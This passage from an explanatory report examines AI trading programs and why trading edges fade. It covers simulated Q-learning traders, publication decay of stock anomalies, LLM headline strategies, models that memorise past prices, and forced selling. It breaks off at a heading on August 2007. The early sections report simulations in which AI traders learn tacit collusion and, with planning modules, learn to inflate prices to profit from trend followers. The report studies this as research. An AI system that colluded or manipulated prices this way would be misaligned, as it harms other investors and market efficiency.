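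How much an AI trader earns also depends on the market in which it learned. Dou and colleagues took rules that AI traders had learned among humans of varying sophistication and applied them in a market that included fully rational humans. Compared with the humans in that market who ignored the price, AI traders earned about 0.01 less if they had learned where every human ignored the price, and about 0.04 more if they had learned among highly sophisticated humans.

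Dou and colleagues gave their AI traders no private information and no power to move the price, to isolate the effect of learning. A trading firm's system may well have both.

### A few large traders that learn to hold back

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies AI traders that know more than the market and are large enough to affect prices. Its model extends Kyle's, in which an informed trader hides its orders among those of noise traders, to several informed speculators who trade repeatedly, each time in a new short-lived asset. The market maker sets a price that balances accuracy against the cost of holding inventory. Another group of investors ignores news and trades only on the current price, buying when the asset looks cheap compared with its long-run value.

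In the simulations, Q-learning programs act as the speculators. Each program chooses how much to trade based on the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price. Dou, Goldstein and Ji compare the programs' profits with those of competitors, who each maximise their own immediate profit, and those of a cartel, whose members trade as one and share the largest possible total profit. The programs traded less aggressively than competitors would and earned more, although they could not communicate and nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

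When noise trading is low and many investors ignore the news, the programs learn a price-trigger strategy. Early on, they choose mostly at random. Trading heavily on good news is profitable against rivals who trade at random, so its scores rise. As random choices become rarer, all the programs trade heavily, news moves the price a long way, and the scores for heavy trading fall. The programs still occasionally try smaller orders, and they learn that these earn more in periods that follow a modest price reaction. Once all the programs trade lightly after a modest reaction, the next reaction is modest too, so the pattern continues. If one program trades heavily and the price jumps, they all go back to heavy trading for a while, which lowers profits for every program, including the one that broke the pattern.

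The price-trigger strategy works only if speculators can infer from the price how heavily the others traded. It breaks down when there is a lot of noise trading, because a price jump may then have nothing to do with the speculators. It also breaks down when few investors ignore the news, because speculators then have to trade cautiously anyway to protect their information, and the price reflects little of their orders.

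The programs can still hold back because of a learning flaw that the paper calls over-pruning. Suppose heavy trading earns 10 on average and light trading earns 8, but noise traders can raise or lower the result of a heavy order by 6. A program's first heavy order coincides with a burst of noise buying, which raises the price it pays, and it earns only 4. Heavy trading now scores below light trading, so the program rarely tries it again and the score stays too low. Had the first heavy order earned 16, the program would have kept trading heavily until the score settled near 10. The programs therefore correct scores that are too high more readily than scores that are too low, and they abandon heavy trading too often. Dou, Goldstein and Ji call the price-trigger route "artificial intelligence" and the over-pruning route "artificial stupidity".

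In their theory, over-pruning can sustain high profits at any level of noise. But *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that in simulations, the programs keep profits high when noise is low or high, but not in between. A likely reason is that moderate noise hides rivals' orders well enough that the price trigger fails, but doesn't cause enough chance losses to teach the programs to avoid heavy trading.

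Adding traders also weakens the effect. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024), in an earlier version of the collusion paper, found that programs using price triggers were less able to hold back as their number rose. In the headline example, this is because each program gains more by buying more while the others hold back. If two programs share the largest possible total of $1,000, one of them can raise its profit from $500 to only $562.50 this way. If ten programs share it, one of them can raise its profit from $100 to $302.50. According to the 2024 version, the over-pruning route works only if all the programs use equally naive algorithms. A program that experimented for longer would discover that heavy trading is profitable and would take profit from the rest.

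These simulations also fix the number of speculators in advance. In a real market, unusually high profits would attract more traders, and each new one would make restraint harder to maintain. Restraint would be more likely to last if something kept new traders out, such as data that only a few firms can buy. It also made the simulated markets less liquid and their prices less informative.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement and that the Wharton paper rules out any agreement or intent. The objection is reasonable for over-pruning, where each program trades too little because of its own past luck. It applies less well to price triggers, where the other programs' reactions make breaking the pattern unprofitable. In both cases, Brown's objection is about what to call the behaviour, and the programs still earn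 profits above the competitive level.

Algorithms that quote prices to other traders show a similar weakness. Colliard's *AI trading algorithms can make markets less competitive* describes research with Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo on these algorithms. Noisy results make it hard for them to learn whether a lower price would earn more, so they stop experimenting too soon and settle on uncompetitive prices. Anyone buying shares on a headline would then pay more for each one, which would reduce the edge even before rivals traded on the same news.

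### Planning ahead against trend followers

Basic Q-learning reacts to past results. Dou, Goldstein and Ji have also studied programs with a planning module, which lets them estimate how a trade will change later opportunities. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market with a few informed speculators, arbitrageurs with limited means to correct mispricing, and trend followers.

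In simulations, the planning programs learned to move the price further than the news justified and profit at the trend followers' expense. In the headline example, competing programs would push the price from $20.00 towards $20.20 and stop. Planning programs might buy until it reached $20.40, at an average price of $20.20. The rise would attract trend followers, and the programs would sell to them at an average of $20.30 as the price fell back to $20.20. If price impact is proportional to the amount traded, that trade would earn twice the $1,000 available from the news alone.

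Dou identifies two obstacles to a scheme like this. Once the price is far above fair value, each program does best by selling before the others, so the joint plan is hard to sustain. And if one program doesn't join the early buying, no large bubble forms, which leaves the others without an effective way to penalise it. When trend following was strong, the simulated programs overcame both problems by learning a layered version of the price-trigger rule, again without communicating.

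Capacity then depends on both the information in the news and the amount of money that follows trends, which determines how much the programs can profit. Some AI traders could be among the losers. In the 40 percent AI population described earlier, price-only learners settle on buying when the price is high, because the price doesn't rise far enough on good news. Planning programs could exploit that habit, although neither model puts the two kinds of trader in the same market.

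### Learners that get in one another's way

In the collusion study, the programs earn more than they would if they competed. *Deep Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) finds the opposite when programs lack the information that makes restraint possible. Its traders see stock characteristics and a measure of other investors' demand inferred from prices, but nothing that depends on past trades, so they cannot learn to punish rivals for what they did last period.

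The simulated market represents ten US stocks. Gufler and colleagues used real data to estimate how a representative investor's demand for each stock depends on its price and on characteristics such as profitability. Part of that demand has no visible cause and fades over time, which makes returns partly predictable. Each AI trader divides its money between one stock and a safe asset for one period at a time. If the traders together hold a fraction s of a company's shares, the logarithm of the share price is higher by −log(1 − s) ÷ (1 − b), where b describes how the representative investor's demand responds to the company's market value. With b at 0.5, buying 1 percent of the shares would raise the price by about 2 percent. The price impact is therefore roughly proportional to the traders' combined holdings.

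The programs use deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network replaces the table of scores. A table can hold only a limited list of situations and actions, but the network can produce any portfolio share for any combination of signals.

Gufler and colleagues judge the programs against rational traders who have the same information and also know how prices form, including how their own trades move them. The rational traders combine all public information into one signal and hold more of a stock when that signal is higher. As they become richer, they hold a smaller share of their wealth in the stock, because their orders move the price further. If the same total capital is split among more traders, each holds a larger share of their wealth in the stock, because each bears less of the cost of moving the price. Adding traders or capital makes the market more efficient and liquid.

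The AI traders always adjusted their positions in the right direction, but by the wrong amount. They cut their portfolio shares too little as they became richer and increased their positions too much as the number of rivals grew. In the square-root arithmetic, ten rational rivals buy about twice as much in total as a lone trader would, and the AI traders overshot that kind of competitive benchmark. Their profits fell below the rational level. They made the market more efficient and liquid, but by less than rational traders would have, and this shortfall appeared as the number of AI traders or their share of wealth grew.

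The cause was experimentation. To learn, each program has to try trades unrelated to the stock's prospects, and those trades move the price. Every other program's returns then partly reflect a rival's experiments, and it cannot separate their effect from its own price impact. The programs also learn while their rivals are still experimenting, then trade against rivals that have stopped. Those rivals' orders correlate much more closely with the public signals than they did during training.

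Gufler and colleagues therefore warn about backtests, which measure how a strategy would have done on past prices. A backtest includes neither the strategy's own effect on prices nor rivals that are learning at the same time, so it can overstate both the strategy's profit and its benefit to the market.

### A formula for how long an edge lasts

Traders also want to know how long an edge will last. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, propose a formula for the half-life of an edge, the time it takes to lose half its initial return:

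half-life = ln 2 ÷ (θ + δ), where δ = N × φ × ρ × a ÷ λ

The natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.693, and θ and δ are rates of decay per month. The paper gives values for some of the terms but not for others:

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Rate at which the edge would fade without AI | 0.012 per month |
| δ | Extra decay caused by AI trading | Derived from the other figures |
| N | Number of institutions | 100 |
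| φ | Share of institutions that use AI to forecast returns | 0.7 |
| ρ | Similarity of the AI systems' signals | 0.6 |
| a | How aggressively each institution trades on the signal | None given |
| λ | Price impact per unit of orders | None given |

Without AI, the half-life is 0.693 ÷ 0.012, or about 58 months. The paper's headline figure is 18 months at current adoption, which requires a total decay rate of 0.693 ÷ 18, or 0.0385 a month, so δ must be about 0.0265. Meng and Chen also work backwards to get δ. They take the 18 months from the decay of investment strategies introduced between 2020 and 2024 and choose the δ that reproduces it. The 18-month figure is therefore an input to the formula, and its appearance in the results is not evidence that AI shortened the half-life. The estimate that 70 percent of institutions use AI has a similar problem, because the paper derives it from the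 similarity of their portfolios, which AI adoption is supposed to help explain.

If price impact is held constant, the fitted formula requires the ratio of a to λ to be about 0.0006. It then predicts that halving AI adoption would lengthen the half-life to about 27 months, while full adoption would shorten it to about 14 months and doubling the number of institutions to 200 would shorten it to about 11.

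These predictions depend on assumptions that are hard to defend. The formula makes decay proportional to the number of AI traders because it keeps each trader's aggressiveness, a, constant as the number of rivals grows. In the square-root example, traders who allowed for rivals placed smaller orders as the number of rivals grew, and total buying levelled off, so decay should level off too.

Dividing by price impact, λ, also seems to be a mistake. Meng and Chen define λ as the amount by which a given order moves the price, so a larger λ should close the gap between price and value faster. In their formula, a larger λ makes the edge last longer. Traders might respond to high impact by dividing their order size by λ, but the price move is order size multiplied by λ, so λ would cancel out. Meng and Chen argue that their main conclusions hold whether λ rises or falls with AI adoption, but that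 doesn't settle where λ belongs in the formula.

The formula also mishandles ρ. Each AI system in the model sees the true signal plus an error, and ρ measures how much of that error the systems share. If ρ were zero, they would all still trade on the same true signal, and their separate errors would largely cancel out. Their combined orders should then erode the edge at least as effectively as when they share errors. But the formula gives no AI-driven decay in that case, because it treats shared errors as if they were the shared signal.

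The paper also states that the half-life falls to zero when every institution uses an identical AI system. But with the paper's fitted values and 100 institutions, its formula gives a half-life of about nine months if price impact is constant, and at least about four months if impact falls with adoption according to the paper's equation.

The paper's idea that edges fail in a cascade is more useful, though it is also untested. Meng and Chen assume that when AI trading has used up one edge, the money moves to the remaining ones. Under the paper's baseline settings, if there are five equally valuable edges, losing one lowers by a fifth the adoption level at which each of the others starts to shrink. Capacity limits support the direction of this effect, since money that leaves one trade adds to the total invested in the others. The size of the effect depends on how much of the money moves and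 how much stays out of the market.

Meng and Chen's figure of a 42 percent rise in the similarity of institutions' portfolios between 2013 and 2024 comes from a calibrated simulation, not from observed portfolios. They set the statistical properties of artificial portfolios to match the quarterly shareholding reports that US institutions file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, then varied AI adoption. The average similarity score of the artificial portfolios rose from 0.21 to 0.30. The 58 percent rise they report among AI-using institutions, against 19 percent for the others, is also simulated, as is the fall in the typical quantitative fund's edge from 3.6 to 1.0 percent a year. They outline tests on real data that would use changes in cloud computing prices and the release dates of language models, but they report only the results they expect. The part of their evidence that comes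 from actual filings is a more than fifty-fold rise in mentions of AI terms, which shows what firms write about their methods, not how they trade.

### Why the models disagree

Traders' size explains most of the difference between models in which they end up with zero profit and models in which they learn to trade less. In *The Limits of AI Trading*, each trader is too small to move the price, so a trader who buys less only gives up profit, and a learning program cannot discover that restraint is profitable. When there are a few large traders, each one's restraint changes the price enough to affect the others' profits.

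A market's position between these cases depends on how many separate learners it contains, which can differ from the number of programs or accounts. Suppose one firm runs a thousand accounts that trade the 20-basis-point edge from the square-root example. If the firm trains its software on the accounts' combined profit, they behave like a single trader, buying $10 million of stock and earning about $6,670. If it trains on each account's own profit, they compete like a thousand rivals, buying almost $22.5 million and earning about $22 in total. A thousand customers of one trading app, each running a copy that maximises its owner's return, resemble the second arrangement even though one company supplies the software.

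The models also differ in what the traders can learn about price impact. A Q-learning program that trades in a live market learns from profits that include the effects of its own orders and everyone else's. A forecasting model fitted to historical prices can't learn these effects, because neither its own orders nor its future rivals' orders affected those prices. It would estimate the edge at the full 20 basis points, so firms relying on it could make the same mistake as the traders who sized their orders as if alone. The traders in Gufler and colleagues' market fall between these cases, because their profits include price impact but mix it with the effects of other programs' experiments.

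Retraining can supply some of the missing information. In Meng and Chen's model, a system that retrains on recent prices measures the edge after its rivals have reduced it. At the paper's fitted values, it would estimate the edge at 31 percent of its natural strength. A trader who acted on that estimate would place smaller orders, which would slow the decay. The half-life formula omits this response because it holds order sizes constant.

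All the learning models need similar situations to recur many times. Dou and colleagues' convergence theorem describes the outcome after an unlimited number of trading periods with the same kind of asset. An edge from trading on real headlines may fade while a program is still learning to use it, leaving the program with a rule suited to past market conditions. Language-model agents raise a different problem, because copies of one model may agree from their first trade, before any has learned from results.

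Researchers cannot yet use market data to tell which model is closest to reality, because they don't know which traders use which algorithms. Goldstein argues that simulations are a credible substitute, since a program cannot distinguish a simulated market from a real one and should behave the same way in both. That holds only if both markets give the program the same inputs. Whether the simulated programs compete or hold back depends on the amount of noise and the number of informed rivals, and nobody has measured either in the markets where AI agents now trade.

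## Market records of edges that faded

A strategy's profits can dwindle because rivals found the same edge and traded it away, as in the models above, or because the market changed and the signal no longer predicts prices, however few people use it. If the strategy relies on a language model, the profits may never have been available. Text from 2022 may include which shares rose that year, so the forecasts of a model trained on it look excellent up to the end of its training data and ordinary afterwards. All three causes produce a record of past profits followed by flat returns, so telling them apart requires other evidence. The longest records come from edges that people and simple programs traded before language models existed.

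### Stock patterns after publication

An edge described in an academic journal becomes public on a known date. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 characteristics that published studies had shown to predict stock returns, such as a company's size or its recent price rise. For most characteristics, they formed a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares with the best predicted returns and shorted the fifth with the worst. They measured each portfolio's return during the years the original study covered, between the end of that data and publication (56 months on average), and from publication up to 2013.

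| Period | Average monthly return | Fall in the simple average | Fall estimated by regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study's data | 0.582% | | |
| After the data ended, before publication | 0.402% | 31% | 26% |
| After publication | 0.264% | 55% | 58% |

McLean and Pontiff report the regression's figures of 26 and 58 percent as their result. The regression compares each pattern with its own earlier returns. Other figures that people cite come from the simple averages, from rounding, or from earlier versions of the paper. In their January 2013 draft, which covered 82 characteristics, the estimated falls were about 10 and 35 percent.

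The 26 percent fall in returns before publication comes mostly from luck. Researchers who test many patterns tend to publish the ones that happened to look best in their data, and that luck doesn't carry over to new data. But some traders read papers before journals print them, so their trading may account for part of the fall. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat 26 percent as the most that luck could explain, which leaves at least 32 percentage points of the total decline attributable to investors who learned of the pattern from the publication and traded on it.

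Trading also became much cheaper over these decades, which could have eroded every pattern, published or not. McLean and Pontiff removed any decline the patterns shared by comparing them with one another in the same month, and returns after publication were still 53 percent lower.

The trading data are also consistent with competition among investors. After publication, trading volume rose in the shares that made up each portfolio, and short selling increased in the shares it shorted. The portfolio's returns moved more closely with those of other published patterns and less closely with those of patterns not yet published, as they would if the same investors now held all the published ones. Returns stayed higher where the shares were hard to trade or had large price swings of their own, which make it costly or risky to bet against a mispricing.

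Later work attributes more of the decline to luck. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* (Falck, Rej and Thesmar, 2021) looked for traits, visible in advance, that predict how much a published strategy's Sharpe ratio will fall. Publication year alone explained 30 percent of the differences in decline between strategies, and each later year of publication added about five percentage points to the fall. That trend could reflect faster competition or researchers searching harder for patterns that look good by chance. The other strong predictors, including the number of steps needed to calculate the signal and how sensitive its original Sharpe ratio was to small changes, pointed to chance.

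Under the price-impact arithmetic for competing traders, in which N of them keep 1 ÷ (N + 1) of an edge, one or two traders would be enough to cut its return by 58 percent. Far more investors than that read finance journals, and they probably left the remaining 42 percent because the measured returns do not subtract trading costs. Once those costs and the risk of holding the shares use up what is left, nobody gains by trading it away.

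### Crowded factors

Investors who build portfolios around a characteristic of this kind call it a factor. Lee (2025), in *Not All Factors Crowd Equally*, tried to describe the decline of factors with a formula. If traders discover an edge at a steady rate λ, its remaining return at time t is

α(t) = K ÷ (1 + λt)

where K is the original return. This curve falls quickly at first and then flattens. The second halving takes twice as long as the first, whereas Meng and Chen's half-life formula gives every halving the same length.

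Lee derives the curve by assuming that N traders share a fixed total profit, so each earns K ÷ N. Competition also shrinks the total, but the curve still holds, because α ÷ (N + 1) follows the same path if N grows by λ a year.

Lee fitted the formula to eight well-known factors over 1995 to 2024, measuring each one's edge by its Sharpe ratio over the previous three years. The formula worked best for momentum, which buys shares that have recently risen and sells those that have fallen. It explained 65 percent of the variation, compared with 61 percent for a steady percentage decline and 51 percent for a straight line. For value, which buys shares that look cheap relative to the company's accounts, it explained 5 percent.

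Lee's explanation is that everyone calculates momentum the same way and so makes the same trade, while investors disagree about what counts as cheap. The other results support this only weakly. Short-term reversal, which buys last month's losers, is as mechanical as momentum, yet the formula accounted for only 15 percent of its variation. The data are also limited, because 30 years contain only ten separate three-year windows and Lee left out the periods when the Sharpe ratio was negative. The formula's lead of four percentage points over the steady decline is too small to show which curve is right.

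A version of the formula fitted to 1995–2015 predicted an average momentum Sharpe ratio of 0.30 for the following years, but the actual figure was 0.15. Lee suggests that exchange-traded funds, which let anyone buy a factor as easily as a single share, sped up the crowding. The formula's accumulated error had a −0.63 correlation with trading in those funds. Two quantities that drift steadily over a decade often correlate that strongly even when unrelated, so the link needs better evidence.

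Knowing which factors were crowded did not help investors choose among them. A strategy that chose factors using Lee's crowding measure had a Sharpe ratio of 0.22, compared with 0.39 for buying the factors that had recently done well. The measure was more closely related to the risk of large losses. Short-term reversal had one of its worst months 16.9 percent of the time when crowded and 9.2 percent when not, though that gap could be due to chance. Momentum had one of its worst months less often when crowded, 10.9 percent of the time compared with 28.2 percent when not, and that gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

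### A signal that the market stopped producing

Crowding is a poor explanation for why profits from short-term trend-following went flat after 2008. *Is Trend Still Your Friend?* examined about 100 futures contracts, which are agreements to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. The signal compared a recent average price with an average over a period four times as long. The fastest version, which looked back over days, had a Sharpe ratio of 0.84 from 1995 to 2009 and 0.12 from 2009 to 2025. The slowest fell from 0.70 to 0.40, a drop that could be noise.

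The funds' own trading costs were too small to explain the fall in profits. Trend-following funds account for about 1 percent of trading in these contracts, and by the square-root law their price impact would lower the Sharpe ratio by about 0.1. Profits also failed to recover when costs and delay were removed, which supports the same conclusion. But this does not rule out competition from rivals, because their trades had already affected the recorded prices.

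The timing is better evidence against crowding. Trend-following funds held the most money in 2022, long after the profits had disappeared. From 2018, market liquidity grew much more than the funds did, so each fund's trades had less effect on prices, but the profits did not return. Crowded strategies usually recover after some of the money leaves.

The edge faded most in contracts whose tick, the smallest step by which the price can move, was small compared with their normal daily price movement. The Sharpe ratio in these contracts fell from about 0.8 to around zero. In contracts with a relatively large tick, it fell only from about 1.4 to between 1.0 and 1.2. Relative tick size was better than contract type or trading volume at separating the contracts that kept the edge from those that lost it.

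In the study's explanation, trend followers create much of the trend they profit from. Their buying pushes the price up, which strengthens the signal and leads others to buy. This is Stein's trade without an anchor, which looks better as more people join it. After 2008, high-speed firms took over most market making, and they tend to withdraw their offers when they detect a large, predictable buyer. In small-tick contracts, few other offers remain when they do, so trend followers had to pay more. They stopped trading fast signals there, and without their orders the trends faded.

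If that is right, the edge disappeared because too few traders were using it. The evidence for the mechanism is indirect, because the study estimated trend followers' orders from a model portfolio instead of observing them. But around 2010, the offers waiting in the market shifted against the orders this portfolio would have placed.

### The headline strategy from 2021 to 2024

The best-known fading edge involving a language model is Lopez-Lira and Tang's GPT-4 headline strategy, which ran from October 2021 to May 2024. It used 159,137 headlines, 82 percent of which appeared outside trading hours. For those, the strategy bought or shorted shares at the next market opening and closed the position at the end of that day. It earned 34 basis points a day before costs, 26 from shorting after bad news and 8 from buying after good news. Holding positions longer earned another 19 basis points on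 the second day and nothing measurable after that.

Most of the opportunity was in small companies. The estimated gap in next-day return between a good and a bad headline was about 17 basis points for most companies and about 98 for the smallest. Large companies showed no drift after bad news.

Before costs, the strategy returned about 700 percent over the whole period. It returned more than 300 percent with costs of 5 basis points for each purchase and later sale, and more than 100 percent with costs of 10. With costs of 20 it lost money, because it paid them on its long and short positions almost every day. Moving only a quarter of the way to its new positions each day cut its turnover by three quarters and raised its Sharpe ratio after costs of 10 basis points from 1.29 to 1.34. The tests apply the same percentage cost to trades of any size, so they do not measure how much money the strategy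 could hold.

The Sharpe ratio fell in every period. The standard errors below are my own approximations, calculated as one divided by the square root of the number of years in each period.

| Period | Sharpe ratio | Approximate standard error | AI tools open to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.0 | Neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 | GPT-3.5 from March, ChatGPT from November |
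| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 | GPT-4 from March |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.5 | All of these |

Lopez-Lira and Tang's theory predicts such a decline as more traders adopt a good language model and prices move closer to the model's forecast. They call the evidence only suggestive because they observed the strategy's decline and the spread of AI separately, and had no measure of how much money was trading on headlines read by a model. They note that changing market conditions could also have lowered the returns.

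The timing is another difficulty. The largest drop came between late 2021 and 2022, mostly before ChatGPT existed, and traders could not have used GPT-4 before March 2023. Professional funds began adopting earlier language models in 2022, so competition could have started by then, but not from copies of the model that produced the scores.

Chance may also explain part of the pattern. The fall from the first period to the last is about twice its standard error, so luck probably doesn't explain all of it, but no single change between consecutive periods is large compared with its standard error. The 6.54 figure comes from only three months.

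The market also changed a great deal in these years, as interest rates rose and share prices fell through 2022. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting*, point out that the same news can move prices in opposite directions at different times. A strong jobs report can raise share prices when inflation is falling and lower them when investors fear higher interest rates. News of fund manager Cathie Wood's trades coincided with gains in fast-growing companies before 2022, but with weaker gains or losses in 2022 and 2023. A model that reads headlines without this context could lose its edge even with no rivals.

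### What happens when ChatGPT is unavailable

ChatGPT outages offer a better way to connect AI use to prices, because they are unrelated to the day's company news. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a study of these outages by Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025). Trading volume dropped markedly during outages, most of all in companies with recent news and those held by institutions that trade often. Price impact and intraday price variation also fell.

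These results suggest that many investors were using ChatGPT to interpret news and trading on what they learned. Kyle's model explains the fall in price impact, because market makers can charge less when fewer informed traders are trading. Cheng, Lin and Zhao also found that AI-assisted trading makes prices more informative in the long run.

Because an outage lasts hours and an edge fades over months, the results do not show that AI users have competed an edge away. A better test would use the price drift that Lopez-Lira and Tang measured. If AI users normally trade this drift away, prices should drift further after headlines that appear while ChatGPT is down.

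Italy blocked ChatGPT for several weeks in spring 2023, and *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI* (2024) cites research that uses the ban to study how investors process information. The ban is a less exact experiment than an outage because foreign investors who trade Italian shares kept their access, so any change in prices would reflect only the loss of Italian users.

AI outages also don't stop the trading programs that people have already written with AI's help. *AIDA* (2026) matched 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers with trades made by bots on two public blockchains, Ethereum and Base. These bots profit from price gaps between exchanges or from placing orders around other people's. During outages, people launched less new trading code, but the bots already running kept trading as before.

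In the same data, the number of Ethereum addresses trading on price gaps quadrupled between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2026. That trading requires only code and public data. "Sandwich" bots, which buy just before someone else's order and sell just after it, need private access to orders, and their number declined. New competitors therefore entered where AI makes the work cheaper. Address counts don't measure earnings, so they can't show how far the extra competition cut profits.

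### Profits that existed only in the test

A strategy can also lose its profits without any change in the market, because the test that found them was flawed. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026) tested language-model agents on 56 large US companies in 2020, 2022 and 2026. It used five models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, though one ran only on recent events. The models ranged from a small open one to mid-size commercial ones, so the results may not apply to the most capable systems.

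In one test, Wang had agents trade around 598 earnings announcements. Two trading days before the market reacted to each announcement, an agent read recent headlines, prices, the results of similar companies and, in some versions, data on short selling. It then chose to buy, short or stay out, and closed any position after the reaction. Wang compared the agents with simpler methods, including buying before every announcement and a standard statistical model fitted to the same numbers.

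Buying before every announcement earned an average of 18.1 basis points after costs, but yearly results ranged from a gain of 71.2 in 2020 to a loss of 32.6 in 2026. The agents mostly bought too, and one model did so before at least 589 of the 598 announcements in every version of the test. The agents correctly predicted the direction of the reaction between 47.3 and 54.5 percent of the time. No agent reliably beat the simple methods, and the statistical model did at least as well as every agent.

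The other test let agents buy shares in the hope of a rebound on 409 days when a company had bad news and its shares fell by 3 percent or more. Buying after every fall beat the average of the 56 companies by 0.94 percent over the next 20 trading days, mostly because of 2020. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash judged almost every fall excessive and bought after 96 percent of them when it could see the company's name, so it earned about the same as buying after every fall. Other agents bought after fewer of the falls, but those purchases did no better.

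The only large gain came from memory. Wang gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna only a company's stock symbol and the dates, and asked which way the shares would move. It was right on 59.2 percent of announcements from before its training data ended and 53.3 percent of later ones. There were only 137 later announcements, so the 5.9-point drop has a standard error of nearly 5 points and could be chance. The 59.2 percent is stronger evidence of memory, because the model had no information to reason from and still did better than every agent that read the news.

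A model's memory of past events can make a strategy look like an edge that rivals discovered and eroded. When Gemini 3.5 Flash knew the company's name, it earned 32.6 basis points per announcement before its training data ended and lost 25.5 afterwards. When Wang disguised names, dates and price levels, the same agent earned only 1.4 basis points in the earlier period. Rivals could not have eroded the earlier profit, because it depended on knowledge of later events that a trader in 2020 or 2022 would not have had. Names made little difference to the other models' earnings trades.

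Language models can recall past share price moves as well as earnings dates. For a companion benchmark in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day stretches of 2022. Its guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual rankings, compared with 0.25 for periods after its training data ended. Lopez-Lira and Tang's sample avoids the clearest version of this problem because it starts after GPT-4's training data ended. GPT-4 also did better relative to the older GPT-3.5 late in the sample, which is the opposite of what leaked knowledge would produce, though this comparison would not detect a leak that both models shared.

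News with the wrong time attached can also create a false edge. Many datasets store headlines by date, so a backtest can respond to a 4:05 p.m. headline by buying at that day's closing price, which was set at 4:00. Wang tested a simple rule on 2026 data that bought after good earnings news and shorted after bad. The rule earned 32.0 basis points a trade when headlines were matched by date, but lost 6.7 when they were matched to the minute and trades were made at the next opening. Lopez-Lira and Tang's strategy also waited for the next opening, so this error does not explain its profits.

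In the main part of the benchmark, six models traded the same 56 companies over the same three periods, using accounts of $100,000. In 91 runs, no agent earned a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and common factors would have earned. This excess return averaged −2.3 percent a year. A single run is too short to detect an edge much smaller than 14 percent a year, so the average across all the runs is better evidence.

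Every model that traded actively was more likely to buy the companies with the most positive headlines, but those headlines had almost no relation to returns over the following week. Wang removed the headlines in one version and gave the agents news about the wrong company in another. Neither change made their returns measurably worse.

Capacity cannot explain the missing profits, because these accounts were too small to move prices much. By the square-root law, a $10,000 order in a share with $1 billion of daily trading and 2 percent daily volatility moves the price by less than one basis point. The results also do not contradict Lopez-Lira and Tang, who found most of the drift in small companies, because Wang's sample contains only large ones. Other traders may have removed the edge in large companies long before language models arrived.

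### Separating the causes

Each cause leaves some traces that the others do not:

| Cause | Pattern in the data | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals traded the edge away | Prices react more at once and drift less later | See whether profits return when traders leave |
| The market changed | Profits fall in some markets and survive in similar ones | Compare markets that differ in one feature, such as tick size |
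| The model remembered the past | Profits stop when the model's training data ends | Hide names and dates, and test on later events |

The size of the first price jump after a headline would help show why the later drift shrank. If rivals using AI had traded the drift away, the price move that used to take two days would now happen in the first minutes. The jump would grow as the drift shrank, and their sum would stay about the same. If the news had simply become less useful for prediction, the drift would shrink without a larger jump. Lopez-Lira and Tang report an average jump of 1.27 percent after good overnight news and an average fall of 1.79 percent after bad. Those averages cover the whole period, so a year-by-year comparison would be needed to show which explanation fits.

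Comparing models whose training data ended at different times could help show whether an edge comes from memory. According to their developers, the data ended in December 2023 for Meta's Llama 3.2, in January 2025 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and in February 2026 for GPT-5.6 Luna. If rivals compete an edge away, all the models should lose it at about the same time, whereas if the edge is memory, each should lose it when its own data ends.

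A trading record can reflect several causes at once. Gemini lost money in 2026, after the period its useful memories covered, but buying before earnings announcements also lost money that year. Wang could separate these causes only because the disguised version of the same agent traded the same announcements.

Tests on events after a model's training also take a long time to give a clear result. Wang had 75 announcements that came after the training of every model, and with so few, an agent would have to be right more than 62.7 percent of the time before Wang could rule out luck. For an agent that was right 53.3 percent of the time, that would take about 900 announcements, or four years of earnings reports from 56 companies. Thousands of companies would produce that many in a single quarter, but they would include small ones, whose shares cost the most to trade.

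## Past cases of crowded exits and flash crashes

When an edge fades gradually, traders lose future profit. They can lose far more if many of them hold the same position and have to sell it at the same time. Several such exits have happened, and the best-documented ones did not involve AI agents. But many AI agents could end up with the same combination of similar positions, borrowed money and automatic selling rules.

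### How one forced sale leads to others

In the square-root example, ten traders each bought about $2 million of a stock that was underpriced by 20 basis points. Together they held $20.4 million and expected to share a profit of about $1,940. Suppose they all bought it with borrowed money. One then loses money on an unrelated trade, and its broker issues a margin call, a demand for more cash or securities to back the loan. The trader sells its $2 million of stock to raise the cash.

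In a normal market, that sale would push the price down by about 9 basis points. The other nine would lose about $16,600 on paper, more than nine times the profit they expected to share. Some of them would reach their loss limits or receive margin calls and sell too, and each sale would lower the price for whoever still held the stock.

Market makers usually slow a fall in price by buying shares and reselling them soon after. In a long decline they lose money on each purchase, and they can't tell whether the sellers need cash or know something bad about the company, so they bid for fewer shares at lower prices or stop trading. If trading volume has halved and volatility has doubled by then, the square-root law gives 2.8 times the usual price impact. Selling the whole $20.4 million would cost an average of 54 basis points, against an edge of 20. The ten traders would lose about $108,000 even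 though their forecast was correct.

Each seller's cost also depends on when it sells. If the ten sell one after another and the price doesn't recover in between, the first pays about 17 basis points and the last about 79. A trader that expects the price to recover may still sell early, because its lender could force it to sell at the lowest price.

### August 2007

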